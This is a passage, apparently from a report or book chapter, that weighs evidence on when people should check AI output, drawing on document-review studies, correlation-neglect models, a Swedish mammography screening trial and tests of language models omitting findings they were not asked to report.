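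Overtrust lowers *c*, because people who believe a wrong mark don't correct it. It usually lowers *w* too. A clerk who approves everything has a *c* and a *w* of zero, so she doesn't change the error rate. Losing track of the situation lowers *c* because some mistakes are visible only to someone who knows the rest of the collection. Overload and fatigue can lower *c* and raise *w*, since a hurried reader may overlook a wrong mark and misread a document that the program marked correctly. Telling a reader to be more sceptical could raise both, and whether that helps depends on which rises more.

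Even when checking reduces errors, it may not be worth the time. The clerk who brought the error rate down from 5% to 3.95% removed 105 mistakes. At 20 seconds a document, the checking took her almost 56 hours, or about 32 minutes for each mistake she removed.

The model weights all errors equally, which can make checking look worse than it is. Suppose the 200 mistakes she corrected were relevant documents marked irrelevant, and the 285 she added were irrelevant documents marked relevant. If missing a relevant document is ten times as bad as including an irrelevant one, her work was valuable even though it increased the number of errors.

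It also leaves out accountability, which may be the main reason for having a person check. Accountability is hard to weigh against error rates, partly because there is little evidence about it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it.

Finally, the model takes *c* as given, but in practice *c* depends on whether the person and the machine make the same mistakes. A clerk who judges 90% of all documents correctly may catch far fewer than 90% of the program's errors if she tends to misjudge the same documents.

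*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right. On those it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. The help was therefore least useful where people most needed to correct the model. Even combining answers that people and the model reach independently can't catch mistakes that both make.

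### What people and machines both know

A second opinion is worth much more when it rests on different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one of them, with no second opinion, has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI merely repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%.

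Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of people who don't allow for the overlap between their own evidence and an AI's. In the model, the person and the AI each see some of the available clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. She knows how good the AI is but treats its advice as if it came from separate evidence, so she counts the shared clues twice. Economists call this correlation neglect. A clerk would make this mistake if she suspected an email because it named the product in dispute, then became much surer when a program flagged it for the same word.

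Let *k* be the strength of what everyone knew beforehand, *h* the strength of the person's own evidence, *a* the strength of the AI's, and *T* their total. Strength here means statistical precision, so stronger evidence gives a closer estimate. If λ is the overlap, the person's average squared error with the AI's help is

1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

The first part is the error she would have if the evidence were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Her error when she works alone is 1/(*k* + *h*), and the AI's is 1/(*k* + *a*). Comparing the three errors shows when each arrangement does best.

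The table shows the results when *k* and *h* are equal. The numbers are the strength of the AI's evidence as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | AI's help makes the person worse | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | Up to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 60% | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| 80% | Below 1.2 | Never | Above 1.0 |

A weak AI does harm only if the overlap is more than half, because otherwise it adds more new evidence than it repeats. As the AI gets stronger, it eventually does better alone at any of these levels of overlap, and it reaches that point sooner when the overlap is greater.

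Amin and colleagues call automation "inevitable" as AI improves, but this follows from their assumption that people keep double-counting. In the same model, a person who allowed for the overlap would never do worse with the AI's advice than without it, and the AI alone would never outperform her. The result therefore supports teaching people what a program's advice is based on, or building programs that look for what people miss, as well as automating.

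In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the same six researchers (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) then tested an extended model on data from an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, saw an AI's response, and answered again. People were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI. Those given GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone would have reached 88.4%. People given Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller and weaker model, did about as well as the model alone (79.5% against 78.7%).

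People gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight an ideal reasoner would have given it, and the estimated overlap was small (7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama), so double-counting was not the main problem. At that level of trust, the model predicts that double-counting would make people do worse than they did alone only if the overlap exceeded about 86%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a strong AI can do better alone, but it barely tests whether a weak one does harm.

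Kong and colleagues also simulated what would happen if people relied on the AI more sensibly when it disagreed with them. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points with GPT-4o, almost to the level of the AI alone, but fell by 1.4 points with Llama. They think accuracy fell with Llama because the simulation used only general measures of how reliable the person and the AI were, while real people could read the AI's reasoning and see when it was bad.

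### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

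The averages hide a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
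| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the checking model, such people correct more of the AI's errors and overturn fewer of its right answers. This explanation fits the two examples well, though the pooled results can't prove it.

Comparing staff and program together with the better of the two alone is a hard test. An office may not know beforehand which is better, and in a small experiment the better score may be partly due to luck. But an office that has measured both and found the program clearly better should not assume that a human check will improve on it.

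The experiments from before mid-2023 mostly used older kinds of AI, but later evidence on generative AI looks similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As of October 2026, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Excluding the outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

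Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests that giving each its own job may work better than having one check the other. However, the analysis covered many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

*AutoAnalysis* itself used automated processing. AI agents screened 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the figures, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from another developer, agreed with 90% of the sampled screening decisions and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. That is encouraging, but if one paper in 20 contained such a mistake, a sample of 30 would include no such papers about a fifth of the time.

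People may also do badly in these experiments because they have no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. When participants received an explanation of the AI's advice but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanation and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included no gain. None of the experiments directly compared people with and without feedback, but the pattern matches the chatbot experiment by Shaw and Nave, in which people who received feedback and payment rejected more wrong answers.

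Evidence from medicine is still too limited to support many conclusions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten suitable studies but could pool only two on diagnostic accuracy. The pooled estimate was a 59% improvement, but the 95% interval ran from a 92% fall to a more than thirtyfold increase.

### Comparing tasks

Six features of a task do most to determine how far to automate it. The table compares three kinds of work.

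| Feature | Power grid control room | Breast cancer screening | Document review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to thousands of alerts a day | Hundreds of images a week for each reader | Thousands to millions of documents |
| Prevalence | Serious faults are rare | Fewer than 1% of women have a cancer to find | Varies, often very low |
| Time for each decision | Under a second to several minutes | Can usually wait days | Can usually wait days or weeks |
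| Miss or false alarm | A miss may cause a blackout, while false alarms distract | A miss may cost a life, while a false alarm causes worry and more tests | Depends on the case |
| Undoing a mistake | Often impossible | Further tests can correct a false alarm, but a miss may come to light too late | Easy for a mark, impossible for a release |
| Ease of checking | Hard while conditions are changing | Fairly easy for a marked spot, harder for a clear image | Easy for one result, hard for thousands of exclusions |

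The volume of work determines whether people can do it without automation. Suppose a control room receives 1,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, and the operator has time to look into 400. If she picks at random, she misses six real alerts a day on average. If a filter hides 900 false alerts a day and one real alert every five days, about 100 alerts a day remain, and she can look into all of them. In a control room with 300 alerts a day, she could examine every alert herself, so the filter would save her time but could also make her miss a real alert she would have seen.

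The same event can need full automation at one step and very little at the next. A short circuit on a power line can damage equipment in less than a second, too fast for a person to respond, so devices called relays disconnect the line automatically. Operators may then have several minutes to decide whether to reconnect it, and a mistake could injure a repair crew, so there is a good case for leaving that decision to them and giving them a clear display of the grid. The dispute over the nuclear simulator showed that it is still unknown how well experienced crews cope when more automated systems give them wrong instructions.

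How cautious a program should be depends on how bad misses are relative to false alarms. If missing a relevant document is 50 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, a document is worth reading whenever its chance of being relevant is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the program's estimates are sound, the office should have people review documents near that line, where the right choice is least clear, before those the program rates at 0.01% or 99%.

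When people need to check a program's work depends on whether its mistakes can be undone. A wrong mark on a document does little harm if someone can correct it later, but a release cannot be undone. An office might therefore let a program mark documents alone and have a person check only the documents selected for release, reading each one before it goes out.

Whether a person adds anything can depend on how easy the program's output is to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a program that helps people review court cases in which the defendant has not responded. The program cited the passages that supported its findings. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about 13 seconds (26%) less per case.

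A clearer display doesn't always have this effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A reviewer can compare a cited claim with the source document, but someone checking an agent may first have to work out what a correct result would look like.

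*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* bases the division on risk alone. It recommends spot checks for low-risk tasks, systematic human review for medium-risk ones, and human judgment with AI only as a preliminary tool for high-risk ones. This is a reasonable starting point, but people may do a high-risk task badly. If the machine makes fewer serious errors and people can't recognise the ones it makes, leaving the task to people increases the risk.

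The order of the work matters too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated case reviews in the US food assistance programme. In one version, staff reviewed only cases an AI had flagged. In the other, they also gave some unflagged cases an ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the payment error target in the first version and 25 in the second. When it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27.

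The combined version worked fairly well despite missed flags because ordinary review could still find those errors. It was more vulnerable when staff failed to correct a flagged error, because flagged cases were not reviewed again. These results come only from a simulation, but the same weakness could affect a document review in which a clerk's decision on a flagged document is final.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

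Screening mammography, the routine X-raying of women's breasts for early signs of cancer, suits automation because there are many images, they can wait to be read, and most show nothing wrong. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week while many programmes are short of staff. People are also prone to error when cancers are rare, as shown by the radiologists who missed about 30% of them in ordinary clinic work.

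The Swedish MASAI trial tested a partly automated approach on almost 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of the women, chosen at random, two radiologists read the images without AI, which is the standard method. For the other half, an AI program gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read images scored 1 to 9 and two read images scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

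| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than most studies of people and AI provide, because the trial was large, randomised, and part of a real screening programme.

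Some early cancers would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers is not always better. The number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, is a better measure because it includes cancers that the radiologists missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, which it describes as a 12% fall.

The trial doesn't establish that fall, because *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's aim was to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did so. The safe conclusion is that radiologists did far less reading without a large rise in missed cancers.

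Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, was significantly higher with AI (80.5% compared with 73.8%). But the researchers calculated it by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if some of them would not have appeared for many years. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years. Longer follow-up could show how many of the extra cancers mattered.

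The trial also doesn't show whether the program's marks on the images, its scores, or both led to the detection of the extra cancers. And because at least one radiologist read every image, it doesn't show what would happen if the program cleared low-risk images without a radiologist.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closer to that question. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists in that study, while AI alone found 2% fewer, a small enough difference to count as non-inferior. In a Korean study where a single radiologist normally reads each image, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review pooled these two studies with MASAI and got an average gain of 13%, but advised against using the figure because the three had tested different things. ScreenTrustCAD replaced a radiologist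 with AI, the Korean study used AI to support one, and MASAI used it to decide how many should read each image. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* likewise notes that the improvements depend on the program and on where it fits into the screening process.

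## Sifting a large document set: the evidence

In document review, as in breast screening, a program can be used at several points, and how much people have to read depends on where it is used. In the four main arrangements, people read everything, read from the top of a list that a program keeps re-sorting, read a sample that trains a program to mark the rest, or write instructions that a language model applies to every document.

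### From full reading to written instructions

When people read everything, a supervisor writes a memo on what counts as relevant, and first-pass reviewers, often junior or contract lawyers, mark each document. Reviewers can become overloaded and tired, and can open a relevant document without recognising it. But because a person has seen every document, somebody may notice a missing month of minutes or an unexpected theme.

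In active learning, a program ranks the documents, a person judges the top ones, and the program learns from each judgment and ranks again. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, designed a version that needs very little setting up:

1. The reviewer supplies a short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document.
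2. The program also needs irrelevant examples, so it borrows some unread documents and treats them as irrelevant for the moment.
3. It works out what separates the two groups and moves the likeliest documents to the top.
4. The reviewer judges those documents, and the program adds her judgments to its examples.
5. The program ranks the rest again, and the cycle repeats until she finds too few relevant documents to justify going on.

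The reviewer still decides which documents are relevant, so a collection with many relevant documents can overload her. The work also gets duller as she goes, because the program shows her the documents most likely to be relevant first. By the end she may read hundreds of irrelevant documents for each relevant one, and people tend to miss rare items in these conditions. Wrongly marking a document "not relevant" does extra harm because the program then ranks similar documents lower. The main drawback of the automation is that nobody opens the documents ranked below the point where she stops.

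A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. To train one, people label a fixed sample of perhaps 2,000 documents, and the program uses those labels to score the rest. The office then picks a cutoff score and accepts the program's answer for documents on either side of it. Reading the sample at a minute per document takes about 33 hours, whether the collection holds 10,000 documents or a million. But staff have read only the sample, so they have to trust the program on the rest.

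With a language model, a lawyer describes in ordinary prose what makes a document relevant, tries the instructions on some documents, and revises the instructions where the marks look wrong. The model then applies the final version to the whole collection. This method requires the least reading, so the office depends most heavily on the machine. If one of 24 reviewers misunderstands the memo, the errors are limited to her share of the documents, whereas a model given ambiguous instructions may mismark every document the ambiguity affects. Staff who have opened few documents will have difficulty noticing these errors.

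The wording of the instructions also determines how cautious the model is. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024) had six models screen abstracts for 23 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical research. The more strongly the instructions favoured inclusion, the more relevant studies the models tended to find and the lower their precision. Precision reached 93% on a test set of 800 abstracts, many of them relevant. Across almost 120,000 abstracts from the full searches, recall ranged from 76% to 100%, but precision fell to between 0.4% and 9.6%, so people would have had to read between about 10 and 250 selected abstracts for each relevant one. Those models are now old, but any test on a sample with an unusually high share of relevant documents will overstate a tool's precision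 in the same way.

### The challenge to exhaustive reading

TREC is a series of events where research groups test search methods on shared collections. In its 2009 legal exercise, two teams that combined software with human judgment got better results than the official assessors could have achieved by reading the whole collection. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) used these results to challenge the assumption, once held by many lawyers, that any shortcut had to match a full reading by people.

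The collection held 569,034 emails, and typically fewer than one in a hundred were relevant to a given request. Even so, precision ranged from 67% to 88%, with recall of 87% where precision was lowest and 69% where it was highest. The results came from two successful teams, so they show what skilled people could do with software rather than what an average office would get. Still, the comparison removed the main reason for treating reading every document as the safe default.

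*From Process to Evidence* (2026) calls e-discovery, the search for evidence in electronic files, a narrow exception to the lack of evidence about legal AI. It is an exception partly because researchers can run repeated trials against "stable ground truth", a fixed set of right answers. A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it is to establish those answers.

### The Redgrave case study

A working paper by Robert Keeling and three colleagues, published by the US law firm Redgrave in June 2026, compared a language model with active learning on the same 45,004 documents from the archive of the drug company Mallinckrodt. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence that the company had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing drugs, so an email about sales visits didn't count just because it mentioned opioids.

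One lawyer wrote the instructions for aiR for Review, a language-model tool sold by the software company Relativity. He went through 43 versions in about 18 hours before running the tool over the whole collection, according to *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks* (Robinson, 2026). The other arrangement was a managed review, in which an outside company, Cimplifi, supplied and supervised a team of 24 reviewers. They used Relativity's older tool, Relativity Active Learning, and read 34,409 documents in the order it ranked them. This took 1,123 hours, or just under two minutes per document. They later read the other 10,595, but the working paper leaves out those hours, which would come to about 350 at the same pace.

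Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) adds that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study, so they had no reason to work more carefully than usual.

Kevin Reiss, a Redgrave lawyer and co-author of the paper, then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of marks. He judged 73 of them relevant, and his judgments became the answer key. The table shows how each arrangement performed on his sample. The numbers of documents marked relevant are calculated from the published recall and precision.

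| Result | aiR | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| 95% interval for recall | 77.9% to 94.2% | 52.3% to 75.3% |
| Documents marked relevant | 224 | 120 |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |

The intervals don't overlap, so the gap in recall is probably not due to chance. Keeling argues in *Results Are In* that the language model was faster and more complete. He accepts that it flagged more irrelevant documents, but thinks this is often worthwhile when a missed document is the greater risk. He also says the study is not a benchmark for every case.

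Keeling's article appeared on the website of Relativity, which has an interest in the result. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* calls the study independent and advertises a 98% reduction in review hours. Relativity's promotion of the study doesn't make the numbers wrong, and it matters less than the fact that the lawyer who wrote the instructions and the expert who set the answer key worked for the same firm.

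### Who has the final say

Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, two researchers at the University of Waterloo, who reached a different conclusion. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026), they argue that the two recall figures measure different tasks. In the managed review, a document counted as found only if a first-pass reviewer marked it relevant, whereas aiR's marks counted without that check.

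If the same reviewers had made the final decision on aiR's selections, its recall would have dropped to 59.5%, because they had rejected about 20 of the 64 relevant documents it found. Even a perfect ranking could not have raised recall above 64% with these reviewers making the final decision, because they found only 47 of the 73 documents the expert accepted. Cormack and Grossman report that the reviewers rejected 34% of what the expert accepted, but 47 out of 73 implies nearer 36%.

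| Who decides | Recall with aiR | Recall with Relativity Active Learning |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The tool alone | 88% | 97.2% |

When reviewers decide, the difference between the tools is small enough to be chance. The 97.2% for active learning alone is less impressive because its cutoff put 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection, on the relevant side, while aiR marked only about 22%. Releasing that many documents would catch nearly everything relevant, but only about 9% of those released would be relevant. Cormack and Grossman expect that this approach would usually be considered disproportionate.

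They have better evidence from a classifier that learned from 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' marks and then scored the remaining documents. It roughly matched aiR at both of the tool's usable settings, the broad one that produced 88% recall and a stricter one that left out documents aiR rated as marginal. Marking 2,000 documents at the reviewers' pace would take about 65 hours, which is more than the 18 hours Redgrave's lawyer spent on instructions but a small fraction of 1,123 hours. Converting the documents into numbers took less than an hour, and the classifier then trained and ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

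Cormack and Grossman also have a stake, since they developed the method they recommend. They tested it afterwards on existing marks, whereas aiR's result came from a lawyer working on instructions for the first time. Their reanalysis is good evidence that the study doesn't establish that language models are better than older methods, but weaker evidence that an ordinary office would do equally well with the classifier.

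The two sides largely agree on what the 64% measures. Redgrave's paper describes it as the combined result of the reviewers, the vendor's quality checks and the team's training, "not a property of the algorithm in isolation". The sides disagree about whether it justified the headline on Redgrave's announcement, that generative AI outperforms technology-assisted review. The figure doesn't justify that claim, because removing the reviewers' veto could account for most of the difference.

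The original comparison still helps an office decide whether to give first-pass reviewers that veto. In this case they threw out about a third of the relevant documents, though they also removed many irrelevant ones. Keeling writes that aiR's selections would go on to possible human review. The full collection would yield about 10,000 of them, which would take about 330 hours to read at Cimplifi's pace. If similar reviewers did that work, recall would fall from 88% to about 60%. To avoid that drop, the office would have to release the documents unchecked or find reviewers who reject fewer relevant ones.

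Cormack and Grossman could not compare the full costs, because Relativity would not tell them how much use a subscription includes or what extra use costs. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 responses that priced both services put language-model review in a lower price band per document than on-site review by lawyers. But a price per document is a poor guide to the total cost if people have to check the results.

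The comparison would change for a larger collection. The 45,004 documents came from a collection of 1.4 million. If 7.3% of the full collection were relevant, as in the sample, about 100,000 documents would be relevant, and reviewers using active learning would have to read at least that many to find them all. Writing instructions or marking a training sample would take about the same time, though running a language model over 1.4 million documents could be expensive.

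The accuracy figures also may not hold elsewhere, because they come from one topic, one team of reviewers and one lawyer's instructions, which Redgrave keeps confidential. The press covered the opioid litigation heavily, so the tools may do worse on an obscure dispute. Redgrave suggests that precision was low because relevant documents were scarce. Cormack and Grossman reply that relevant documents were much scarcer in the 2009 exercise, where precision was more than twice as high. The two tasks may have differed in difficulty, but scarcity alone can't explain the low precision.

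### Disagreement about what is relevant

Recall and precision depend on whose judgment counts as correct. The Redgrave expert and the first-pass reviewers agreed on about 90% of the sample, but mostly because both marked the same documents irrelevant. A more demanding measure, called overlap or the Jaccard index, divides the number of documents both sides marked relevant by the number at least one side marked relevant. The expert marked 73 documents relevant and the reviewers marked 120, with 47 in common, so the overlap was 47 / (73 + 120 − 47), or 0.32.

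Low overlap limits the score that anyone can get. If two people mark the same number of documents and their overlap is *J*, the recall of either one judged against the other is

2*J* / (1 + *J*)

The table applies this formula to overlaps that Cormack and Grossman collected from earlier research.

| Who judged | Overlap | Recall if both mark equally many |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of professional reviewers, lowest result | 0.158 | 27% |
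| Two sets of professional reviewers, highest result | 0.350 | 52% |
| One state archivist at two different times, lowest result | 0.602 | 75% |
| One state archivist at two different times, highest result | 0.806 | 89% |

A careful professional reviewer could therefore score about 50% or less against a colleague's judgments. Even the archivist would have scored no more than 89% against his own earlier judgments. aiR found 88% of the documents that one expert judged relevant on one reading. Another expert might have judged different documents relevant and given aiR a different score.

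Disagreement matters less when researchers compare two tools on the same task, because an assessor's peculiarities should affect both. This holds only if neither tool has a special connection to the assessor. At its stricter setting, aiR agreed with the expert more closely (0.42) than either the classifier (0.36) or the first-pass reviewers (0.32). This could reflect a real advantage of the language model, or two lawyers at the same firm having similar ideas of relevance. Using an expert from another firm could help distinguish between these explanations.

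The classifier agreed with the expert more than the reviewers who trained it did. This can happen when reviewers' mistakes are scattered, because a program trained on 2,000 marks learns the general pattern rather than individual mistakes.

The expert also changed some of his own answers after Redgrave showed him aiR's reasons and citations for 151 documents that the tool had marked relevant and he had not. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*. If the ten changes were right, he had missed 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%, on his first reading.

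Keeling sees this as a benefit, since the tool directed an expert's attention to documents he had misjudged. Cameron objects that nobody can tell whether the tool's reasons corrected the expert or only persuaded him. The expert kept his original answer on 135 of the 151 documents, so he was not simply deferring to the machine. But aiR had already marked all 151 relevant, so any change to relevant could only improve its score. A fairer test would also give the expert reasons to doubt the documents he had marked relevant, and have a second expert judge the disputed ones without seeing the tool's reasons.

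### When nearly everything must be found

Courts can tolerate some missed documents in a lawsuit because they ask whether the search was reasonable and proportionate. In January 2026 LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) predicted that people would keep making the final decision on which documents go to the other side, partly because no court had yet declared language-model review reasonable for that purpose. In June a federal magistrate judge in California, ruling in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, applied the ordinary standard to LinkedIn's use of the generative AI tool aiR. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that she treated it like earlier forms of technology-assisted review. The ruling required opponents to identify a specific deficiency before demanding more information about the tool's results, but it didn't certify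 the tool's accuracy.

A systematic review is supposed to include every eligible study, which is a much harder standard. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) tested whether a program could safely reduce the reading. They repeated the searches for 25 recent Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, rank 144,120 abstracts by how likely each was to belong in its review. The instructions gave the review's criteria and one example of an included study. They then checked where the 1,123 publications that the reviews had included ranked.

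| Type of publication | In the top 15% of the ranking | Abstracts ranked above the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Main results of a study | 79.4% (425 of 535) | 89% |
| Supplementary, such as protocols and interim findings | 65.1% (383 of 588) | 96% |

Finding four-fifths of the main publications in 15% of the reading is a good result for someone who wants a quick overview. The same ranking saves a Cochrane review very little reading, because a team that needs every main publication would have to read almost to the end. The 89% is a worst-case figure that depends on the lowest-placed publications, but a review that must find everything has to plan for the worst case. Another 109 main publications fell outside the top 15%, so the problem was not limited to one outlier.

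Sung and colleagues also tried ASReview, an active learning program, on ten of the reviews. They started it with three included studies per review and stopped after at most 500 abstracts. It found 89% of the included publications within at most about 6% of the abstracts. The other 46 publications were among the unread abstracts, and it might have found them soon afterwards if screening had continued. The two tools were tested on different numbers of reviews under different rules, so these figures don't show which is better.

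The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, and Sung and colleagues expect newer models to improve. They also acknowledge that better instructions might have helped. An office with a newer model would need to check where it places the lowest-ranked relevant documents, since the average ranking could improve while a few of them remain near the bottom.

### The unread tail

Nobody reads the documents below a program's cutoff. In the Redgrave sample, nine of the 776 documents that aiR did not mark were relevant, which suggests about 400 in the whole collection. The managed review missed nearly three times as many, but a person had opened each one, so better readers might have recognised them. To recover aiR's misses, an office would have to start reading through roughly 35,000 documents that nobody would have opened in a real review.

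Relevant documents can be lost before the tool runs. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to select the documents it gave to aiR. The plaintiffs wanted the tool to process all the files of the 19 employees concerned, but the judge refused because they had not shown that the search strings were deficient. Any relevant email that used other words never reached the language model. If the search strings capture 70% of the relevant documents and the tool's recall on those is 88%, overall recall is about 62%.

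Active learning helps the reviewer decide when to stop, because she can see how often relevant documents still turn up. If she found two in the last 500, then at two minutes a document she will need about eight hours to find the next one, and she may reasonably decide it isn't worth it. A classifier that estimates its own recall at each cutoff can help her make a similar decision. Cormack and Grossman object that aiR offered only two usable cutoffs and no principled way to choose between them.

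A falling rate of discovery can still mislead, because it reflects only the kinds of document the program has learned to rank highly. If the engineers used a code name for the faulty product, their emails might all be ranked near the bottom, and the reviewer would see the same reassuring decline. Long documents are another risk. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) compared language models' judgments with passages that people had highlighted in Wikipedia articles, and found that the models had trouble when only a small part of a long article was relevant. A single damaging paragraph in a 60-page report could cause the same trouble.

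Sampling the rejected documents can show roughly how many relevant ones remain, provided the people who read the sample recognise them.

### Findings that nobody requested

A tool can also process a document correctly and fail to report the most important thing in it. Suppose a lawyer asks for emails about drug marketing, and one email describes a plan to destroy safety records. The model may rightly mark that email as unrelated to marketing, while a person doing the same search might tell a supervisor about the plan.

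Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this kind of omission with 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a nodule, a small lump in the lung, along with a separate and potentially life-threatening problem such as a collapsed lung. Four language models received the same descriptions with different instructions. When the instruction was to report all significant findings, they mentioned the dangerous problem almost every time. When it was to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, the rates were much lower:

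| Model | Reports that mentioned the dangerous finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

The models could evidently report the problem, so the narrower instruction caused the omission. When Shin told them to report only the nodule, all four left out the danger every time. That result is less troubling because they were following an explicit order, whereas a request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid a warning.

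More capable models did not reliably avoid the gap. On a smaller set of 24 descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the danger in its usable answers to either narrow instruction. However, only nine of its answers to the work-up request could be compared with its answers to the open request. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the danger in 83% to 96% of cases. An office can't assume that a newer or larger model will include information it wasn't asked for.

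People also miss what they weren't asked to look for. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 eye specialists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had a melanoma. A first-pass reviewer with a quota and nine tags to consider may also ignore everything outside those tags. But she can at least call someone over, while a tool that returns only "relevant" or "not relevant" can't give a warning.

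The most effective remedy in the experiment was to give a second model an open-ended task. Shin gave it each narrow report along with the original description and asked it to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. It flagged the dangerous finding in all 24 cases. On 24 similar descriptions with no hidden danger, it raised three false alerts.

These were short, artificial texts in which the danger was stated plainly, and other language models judged the answers. Real email is longer and vaguer, and what counts as important in a lawsuit is harder to define than a collapsed lung. If the false alert rate still held for real documents, an open-ended second reading of 10,000 of them would produce about 1,250 false alerts, which would take about 21 hours to check at a minute each. The second reading would also have to include the documents marked irrelevant, since the plan to destroy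 safety records would be among them.

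## Estimating what a document search has missed

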